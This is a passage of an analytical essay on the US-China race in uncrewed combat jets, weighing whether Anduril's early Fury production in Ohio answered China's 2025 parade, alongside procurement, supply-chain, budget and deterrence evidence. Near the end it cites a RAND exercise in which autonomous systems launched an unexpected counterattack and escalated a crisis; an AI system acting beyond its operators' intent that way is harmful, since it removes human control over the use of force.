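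That is hard to reconcile with the officials' verdict in the April 2026 newspaper article. The officials may have had newer intelligence, which outsiders can't check. They may also have been judging all autonomous weapons, and China could be ahead in small drones without being ahead in combat jets. But if they based their verdict mostly on the parade, it is subject to the same doubts as the parade evidence.

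When China showed four new designs on 3 September 2025, the YFQ-42A had been flying for one week and the Fury's first flight was still eight weeks away. An American official who saw those designs had some reason to worry. By the time the article appeared, the Fury had passed several flight tests, and harder ones followed. This progress weakened the claim that the United States was behind in wingmen during 2026, although the GJ-21's landing strengthened the claim for aircraft at sea.

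The department also described broader Chinese weaknesses. The PLA hasn't fought a war in decades, and its current weapons and command structure are untested in combat. State-owned companies dominate the arms industry and face little competition, so they have little reason to cut costs. That could be a serious problem for aircraft meant to be cheap enough to lose.

### What Georgetown found in Chinese procurement records

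In CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2 March 2026), the Georgetown researchers Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is bringing AI into its forces through many small improvements, according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. Subsidies and tax breaks encourage Chinese technology companies to adapt civilian products for the military. American weapons buying, by contrast, has long "moved at a glacial pace".

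The essay is about how fast each country is improving, and a country can improve faster and still be behind, so it doesn't establish that China's combat jets are better. The Fury is also a partial exception to the glacial pace of American procurement, since the Air Force went from choosing Anduril to ordering production aircraft in 26 months.

The researchers based their argument on thousands of the PLA's public requests to suppliers. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, these records show work on drone swarms, target detection, ship tracking, cyber defense and autonomous decision-making. "China's Military AI Wish List", a fuller study published by CSET in February 2026, covers requests from January 2023 through December 2024.

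A request for proposals is a kind of wish list, in which a military unit invites companies to offer something it wants. A unit that asks for software to control a drone swarm may not have it yet, and the request doesn't show whether any company supplied it.

Contract awards are stronger evidence because someone has agreed to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. Of the 1,560 winning organizations it identifies, only 338 (22 percent) won more than one contract.

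The large number of one-time winners is consistent with a military trying many ideas at once. It also suggests that many projects were small experiments, some of which will never lead to a weapon. The most successful bidders were still mainly state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA, so new technology companies had not displaced the older arms industry.

These records are good evidence of how widely the PLA is experimenting with AI, but not of how well its combat jets perform. They end eight months before the parade, and China probably keeps its most sensitive aircraft contracts secret. The essay and the newspaper article aren't fully independent of each other, because Probasco contributed to both.

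### Output and fleet size

There are no public figures for how many GJ-11s China has or builds each year, or for the four parade designs. Even if NIDS is right that one of those four was entering mass production in 2025, its production rate is not public. The only public count for the Fury is one finished aircraft from Ohio.

American plans are a poor basis for comparing fleet sizes because they keep changing. In April 2024, Frank Kendall told a congressional subcommittee that the Air Force planned to acquire up to 2,000 CCAs, according to the Arms Control Association. The current goal is at least 500 by 2032. Both figures are procurement goals, so neither can be usefully compared with the handful of aircraft displayed on trucks in Beijing.

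China can afford a large fleet. The Department of Defense estimated that China's military spending in 2024 was $304 billion to $377 billion, or 32 to 63 percent more than the announced budget of $231 billion. China now spends more on military equipment than the United States does, according to a consultancy's study covered in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). Neither estimate separates out spending on uncrewed jets.

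Satellite images may eventually provide better evidence. Rows of identical drones at several ordinary air bases would show that China was building them in quantity, though a count would miss any aircraft in hangars.

Each side also needs more than jets. The Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Out of Ammo* (2026) that the United States had depleted its weapons stocks and could no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A large fleet of Furies would be of limited use if the Air Force ran short of missiles for them to carry.

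### Magnets, engines and drone parts

China's supply position is strongest in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and the magnets made from them. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets. Aircraft makers use these magnets in generators, pumps and the small motors that move control surfaces, because they produce a lot of force for their weight.

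The Department of Defense listed critical minerals among the supply chains China uses to pressure other countries. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Licensing lets officials delay a shipment or ask who will use it, so it can disrupt a weapons program without a formal ban.

It is uncertain how much the Fury depends on Chinese materials because Anduril hasn't published a parts list. The company's heavy use of commercial components makes it easier to find substitutes for some parts, but it may make Chinese materials harder to trace, since a commercial supplier may not know where the metal in a motor came from. The Fury's parts list has about 5,000 entries, so if one percent contained Chinese magnets, Anduril would have to trace about 50 parts.

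Such a part can go unnoticed, as one did in the F-35. In September 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for about a month after learning that a magnet in a pump contained an alloy from China. The magnet posed no safety risk, but it broke American procurement rules, and the Pentagon had to grant a waiver before deliveries could resume. With some exceptions, the rules bar the Pentagon from buying weapons with Chinese-made magnets. From January 2027 they are due to also cover the mining and refining of the metals in those magnets, while Anduril is trying to increase production.

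Fury production needs only a small quantity of magnets. If each aircraft contained 20 kilograms, a figure used here only for illustration, the Ohio line would need 3 tonnes a year at full capacity. MP Materials, an American company partly owned by the Pentagon, designed its first magnet factory in Texas to make about 1,000 tonnes a year. A modest stockpile could therefore protect the Fury from a general shortage. The greater danger is losing access to a specialized part that has only one supplier, especially a part containing heat-resistant samarium magnets, because China has refined nearly all of the world's samarium.

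China also dominates the supply of motors, batteries and cameras for small drones. After China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries. China has sanctioned Anduril too, over American arms sales to Taiwan. But the Fury has more in common with a business jet than with a battery-powered quadcopter, so China's dominance in these parts threatens Anduril's smaller products more than the Fury.

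Engines are a weak point for China. The Department of Defense expected only gradual progress in Chinese engines because of long-standing technical problems. China has asked Russia for aircraft engine technology, but Russia has been reluctant to provide it. The Fury's engine comes from an American company. China does make small jet engines and exports some to Russia for military drones, so the problem may matter more for the large uncrewed fighters than for the smaller wingmen.

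China was also short of advanced AI chips in 2024. It tried to cope by stockpiling them, buying through shell companies and getting more out of weaker chips, according to the Department of Defense. A combat drone needs relatively little computing power on board, so the shortage would hinder the training and simulation used to develop its software more than the production of the aircraft.

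## Whether the early start answered China and what it changes

Anduril began producing Fury 100 days before its original target of July 2026. China may have prompted the early start, since it appeared to be ahead in uncrewed combat aircraft and the Pentagon was pressing American companies to hurry. But Anduril had other reasons to hurry, so these facts do not show that the pressure caused the early start.

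The New York Times was more careful than some accounts based on its article. Three officials told the newspaper that the American program lagged China's, but it cited only one defense official as saying that the early start was part of an effort to close the gap. That official may have meant only that the Fury would help close it, not that the gap had determined the aircraft's schedule. The newspaper still called the American move a "countermove", and Harici went further, calling the aircraft a "direct response" to the parade.

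### What the dates rule out

China held its parade on 3 September 2025. By then the CCA program was more than two years old and the Air Force had chosen Anduril to build prototypes. The company had also published its July 2026 target and hired its first workers in Ohio. The parade can't have caused any of this, and at most it explains why production began in March instead of July.

There was enough time for the parade to have hastened production, which started 201 days later. Anduril first published a target earlier than July in late January 2026, so a Pentagon push the previous autumn could have led the company to move up its schedule.

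Some of the lead may predate the parade, though. According to Aviation Week, Anduril expected to open the first building in early 2026 when it applied for local tax incentives in 2025. If the company applied before September, it was already planning to open early. John Malone's remark in July 2026 that he felt no pressure to speed up is the most direct evidence against the official's account, but an executive might also say that to reassure a customer that nobody had rushed the work.

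The war with Iran fits the timing even less well because it began in February 2026, after Anduril had moved its target date up. Reuters nevertheless linked the start of production to interest in uncrewed aircraft after battlefield successes in Ukraine and Iran. Keith Flynn, who oversees Anduril's production, told Axios that the company could see how quickly countries were using up weapons and would have to replace them. That demand is a good reason to build missiles, but nobody had used a Fury in either war.

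### How the Pentagon pressed companies

Plenty of public evidence shows that the Pentagon pressed companies to hurry, but the pressure began before the parade. In an April 2025 executive order, the president directed the department to deliver weapons "at speed and scale". In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to buy small drones much faster, the Arms Control Association reported, though the Fury was in a separate program.

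The largest push came on 7 November 2025, when Hegseth told defense executives at the National War College that the large established contractors had to focus on speed and volume and "invest their own capital to get there", or they would "fade away". Anduril was among the newer companies in the audience, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Demands Firms Speed Weapons Development or Fade Away* (2025). It had announced its factory almost ten months earlier, so Hegseth was asking its bigger rivals to do what Anduril was already doing.

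Hegseth didn't present the speech as an answer to the parade. In Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, he describes an adversary that governs through five-year plans, then reveals that he means the Pentagon's bureaucracy, not the Chinese Communist Party. He borrowed the passage, almost word for word, from a speech Donald Rumsfeld gave as defense secretary on 10 September 2001. Hegseth did warn later in the speech that America's adversaries were developing weapons at a sobering rate. CSIS's *What to Expect from Secretary Hegseth's November 7 Speech* named both China and the weakness of American industry as reasons for the reforms.

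A memo issued with the speech contained the actual changes, which the law firm Covington explained in *From DAS to WAS* (2025). Each group of related programs would get a single executive with authority to give up some requirements for speed. Competing prototypes would replace lengthy studies of alternatives. The Pentagon would want at least two qualified suppliers in production for critical parts of a program. Contracts would reward early delivery and penalize delay.

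The CCA program already had competing prototypes and two companies, so the memo endorsed much of what the Air Force was doing. The rewards for early delivery were new, but the guidance on them wasn't due until 6 May 2026, 44 days after production began in Ohio. Anduril could have expected such rewards, but it wasn't yet working under the new rules.

The effect of Hegseth's push is easier to see in the Air Force's behavior than in Anduril's. Hegseth said an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands was "infinitely better" than a perfect one that never arrived, and Colonel Timothy Helfrich later said nearly the same about the Fury. The Air Force also said it awarded the June production contracts four months early. These are good signs that the push reached the office buying the aircraft, but the Ohio line had already been running for almost three months by June.

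### The order Anduril wanted

Competition for the Increment 1 production order explains the timing better than the race with China does. The Air Force had promised a decision by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, and a working production line would help Anduril's case because the company had never built a large jet in quantity.

At the planned pace, one shift takes 22 weeks to build a Fury. If work had begun on 1 July, as originally scheduled, Anduril would have finished its first Ohio aircraft in early December, two months after the Air Force's 30 September deadline. To finish one by the deadline, it had to start by about 29 April. If Anduril wanted to show the Air Force a finished Ohio aircraft before the decision, it therefore had a reason to start at least two months early, even without the parade in Beijing.

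Breaking Defense wrote in March that Anduril was seeking the lucrative follow-on contract, and company executives told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they expected the first aircraft that summer.

The competition may not have been decisive. Anduril was unlikely to end up without an order, and Palmer Luckey said the company would "be fine" if it lost, according to Axios' *Anduril's Ohio weapons plant goes live "in a matter of weeks"* (2026). But the two companies still had to compete over how many aircraft each would build, and few founders would say publicly that their company depended on one contract.

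In the same interview, Luckey said Anduril couldn't wait for the government to place an order and pay for it before building. He said he would feel stupid if he won contracts for weapons that could deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and the war came during the three years it took to deliver them. This explains why Anduril built a factory without an order, a decision it had made by January 2025, but it doesn't explain the 100 days. Luckey also spoke of "pressure from the department", but he was describing how bluntly officials criticize defense companies, not an instruction to start the Fury early.

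Pressure from the Pentagon and competition for its contract are also hard to separate completely. Aviation Week reported that officials had demanded that companies pay for factories up front and accept that orders might not follow. The Pentagon's main leverage over Anduril was a contract it hadn't yet awarded, so a company competing for it was also responding to pressure.

Anduril most likely hurried to win an order in a program that the Air Force had created largely because of China. The parade may have added some urgency, but the only public evidence that it changed the schedule is one unnamed official's remark. If a company schedule from August 2025 already showed a start in spring 2026, that would rule out the parade as a cause of the early start.

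*Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article, notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy put homeland defense first and deterring China second. Officials could still worry a great deal about Chinese jets, but it is too simple to treat every effort to speed up production that year as a response to China.

### The money for autonomous weapons

The newspaper's figure of more than $13 billion for autonomous systems also predates the parade. It matches the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2026, which Breaking Defense reported in June 2025. Harici called it additional funding, which makes it sound like a reaction to what China had shown.

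An official broke down the autonomy total in the Pentagon's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*. Aerial vehicles would get $9.4 billion, surface vessels $1.7 billion, and shared software and other supporting technology $1.2 billion, with smaller sums for ground and underwater vehicles. The aerial money included remotely piloted aircraft, so a large part of it was for drones that aren't autonomous in the sense that worries critics. The CCA request that year was $807 million, equal to about 6 percent of the autonomy total.

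It was the first time the department had listed autonomy in its own section of the budget, which makes comparisons with earlier years difficult. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, also found that the total was spread across hundreds of separate entries.

Nine days after the newspaper article, the Pentagon made a far larger request. It asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics under attack in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). It asked for another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone weapons and advanced systems, including CCAs, so the $53.6 billion did not include the Fury's funding.

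| | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | $53.6 billion, counted more broadly |
| Counter-drone weapons | $3.1 billion | Part of the $21 billion |
| CCA | $807 million | About $2.5 billion, including advance purchases |

The headline figure quadrupled, but the two totals don't cover the same things. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the new total covered all uncrewed efforts for the first time, including training, operations and maintenance. The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, would also rise, from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, but much of that increase could come from moving programs under one heading.

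When DefenseScoop asked about the increase, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine, where drones were fighting other drones cheaply and in large numbers. That war supports the case for small drones more than the case for a $30 million jet.

Congress hadn't provided all this money by the autumn. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Senate appropriators doubted that another reconciliation bill would pass (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). If it failed, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect low-cost drones and autonomous systems (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Whether a CCA would count as low-cost is unclear. In late October, both the bill's passage and the start-up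 money for Hegseth's planned autonomous warfare command were still in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

For a factory, the way money arrives matters almost as much as the amount. In 2025 a Pentagon official argued that reconciliation gives companies a stronger signal because the military can spend the money over ten years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argued the opposite, that progress depends on steady increases and can't come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee's argument is stronger for the Fury. A single large sum could pay for a batch of aircraft, but Anduril would take a risk by hiring a second shift without knowing who would pay for the next batch.

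### What 100 days are worth

Starting 100 days early moves the whole production schedule forward. On any later date, Anduril should have as many aircraft as it would otherwise have had 100 days after that date. The gain is therefore:

extra aircraft on a given date = aircraft the line would build in 100 days

A 100-day head start yields about 14 more aircraft at 50 a year (50 × 100 ÷ 365) and about 41 more at 150 a year. Both figures assume that the line has reached the stated pace and that a later start would have delayed reaching it by 100 days. Neither figure applied in 2026, when the first aircraft alone took 126 days.

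The early start also adds no aircraft to the final total if orders limit production. If the Air Force buys 75 Furies, Anduril will build 75 whether it started in March or July. Starting early only lets it finish the last one up to 100 days sooner, and the line will then go idle sooner too unless another order follows.

In a war, the number available on the first day would matter more than the final total. If each crewed fighter flew with two CCAs, 14 extra Furies would be enough for seven fighters. Those 14 Furies could help in a single battle, but they are less than 3 percent of the 500 aircraft the Air Force wants by 2032.

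Even this gain depends on airframes being the last thing the Air Force is waiting for. It doesn't plan to choose the Fury's main mission software until summer 2027, and units also need trained crews, missiles and spare parts. If the software arrives last, finishing a jet 100 days early won't make it fully useful any sooner.

The early start can still help with testing and training in the meantime. Anduril finished its first Ohio aircraft while the Air Force was trying out CCA tactics at Creech Air Force Base, as Quwa's *Anduril Rolls First Ohio-Built FQ-44A Fury Off the Arsenal-1 Line* (2026) noted. Those trials used a single Fury. With a second, a unit can practice with two at once or keep flying when one needs repairs.

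The early start also helps the factory. If Anduril discovers in May instead of August that a supplier's parts are faulty, it has three more months to fix the problem before larger orders arrive. That extra time may matter more than 14 aircraft, provided the company doesn't build many jets with a fault that flight testers haven't found yet.

### Does faster production deter a war?

Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that a war between great powers would be a contest of production and attrition. He said the United States might be ready for the first day, but "we are utterly unprepared for day 30, let alone day 300".

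The argument for deterrence is that Chinese leaders would be more likely to attack Taiwan if they expected to win quickly, and a quick victory would be less likely if the United States could keep replacing lost aircraft for months. A factory could therefore help prevent a war even while building few jets, as long as China believed the factory could soon build many more. Luckey made a similar argument to the New York Times, comparing the buildup of AI weapons to the "mutually assured destruction" of the Cold War.

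The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear weapons deter because each side knows the other could destroy it even after suffering a surprise attack. A Fury can't do damage on that scale, and China can't judge the software that would make it dangerous. No pilot dies when an uncrewed jet is lost, which could also make leaders more willing to risk a clash.

A stronger objection to the case for deterrence is that a visible buildup can tempt a rival to attack before the buildup is complete. If Chinese leaders expect 500 American CCAs by 2032, they might prefer a war in 2029. Supporters of faster production can rightly answer that building slowly would lengthen the dangerous period, but 100 days hardly shorten it. Brose's argument better supports retaining trained workers and keeping stocks of parts and missiles, which would let the factory speed up in a crisis.

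*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that the United States needs drones in enormous numbers, which is a better argument for cheaper weapons than for the Fury. The paper notes that Ukraine produces 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. At its full advertised capacity, the Ohio line would build 150 Furies a year. The aircraft do very different jobs, but anyone persuaded by Ferguson should care more about whether the factory's other production lines open on time than about the Fury's early start.

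### Does it make rivals hurry and weaken human control?

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who helped start the Pentagon's use of AI to analyze drone footage, told the New York Times that he feared an "escalatory spiral". He said countries could field unsafe and untested weapons "because we each feel like the other side is hiding something from us".

The events of 2025 and 2026 partly fit this pattern. American officials saw new jets on trucks at a parade in Beijing and concluded that their own program was behind, although the parade revealed little about how well the jets work. Chinese officials following the news from Ohio can similarly read that the line is able to build 150 jets a year, but not how many it has built. If they plan for 150 a year, they will hurry too, which will give American officials new evidence of a Chinese threat.

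Haste could also weaken human control. If one side's aircraft attack without a pilot's approval, the other side will feel pressure to drop that requirement. The newspaper also described an exercise by RAND, a research organization that works with the military, in which an American and Japanese system responded to a North Korean missile launch with an unexpected counterattack. RAND concluded that the systems' speed had led to unintended escalation. The exercise shows how a weapon could make a crisis worse before anyone decided to, though not how likely that is.

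The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon has cut back on testing major weapons and assessing harm to civilians while hurrying to adopt AI. In his November speech, Hegseth listed "excessive testing oversight" among the burdens he would remove. Some oversight probably is excessive, but new software that helps choose targets is a poor place to reduce it.

Assembling a Fury in March instead of July doesn't change who authorizes it to fire. The risk would come later, if dozens of finished jets lacked mission software and officials accepted a version that wasn't ready so they could use the jets.

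The best reply to Shanahan is that a country can't safely slow down alone. Ferguson argues that arms control would require every major power to comply, and that inspectors couldn't reliably check compliance because software and training data are so easy to hide. This is a serious objection to a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It is a much weaker reason to test less, because the Air Force can test its own aircraft thoroughly whatever China does, and a Fury that attacks the wrong jet could kill the American pilot flying beside it.

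Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, rejects the idea of an AI arms race. He told the newspaper that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that nobody speaks of an electricity arms race. His point is fair for AI as a whole, but less so for uncrewed fighters, which are weapons that each side watches and tries to match.

Limited agreements are possible even without inspections. In 2024 the United States and China made a nonbinding pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A similar pledge for uncrewed combat jets would be harder to reach, because both militaries expect to use them in battles where an enemy may cut the link to the pilot.
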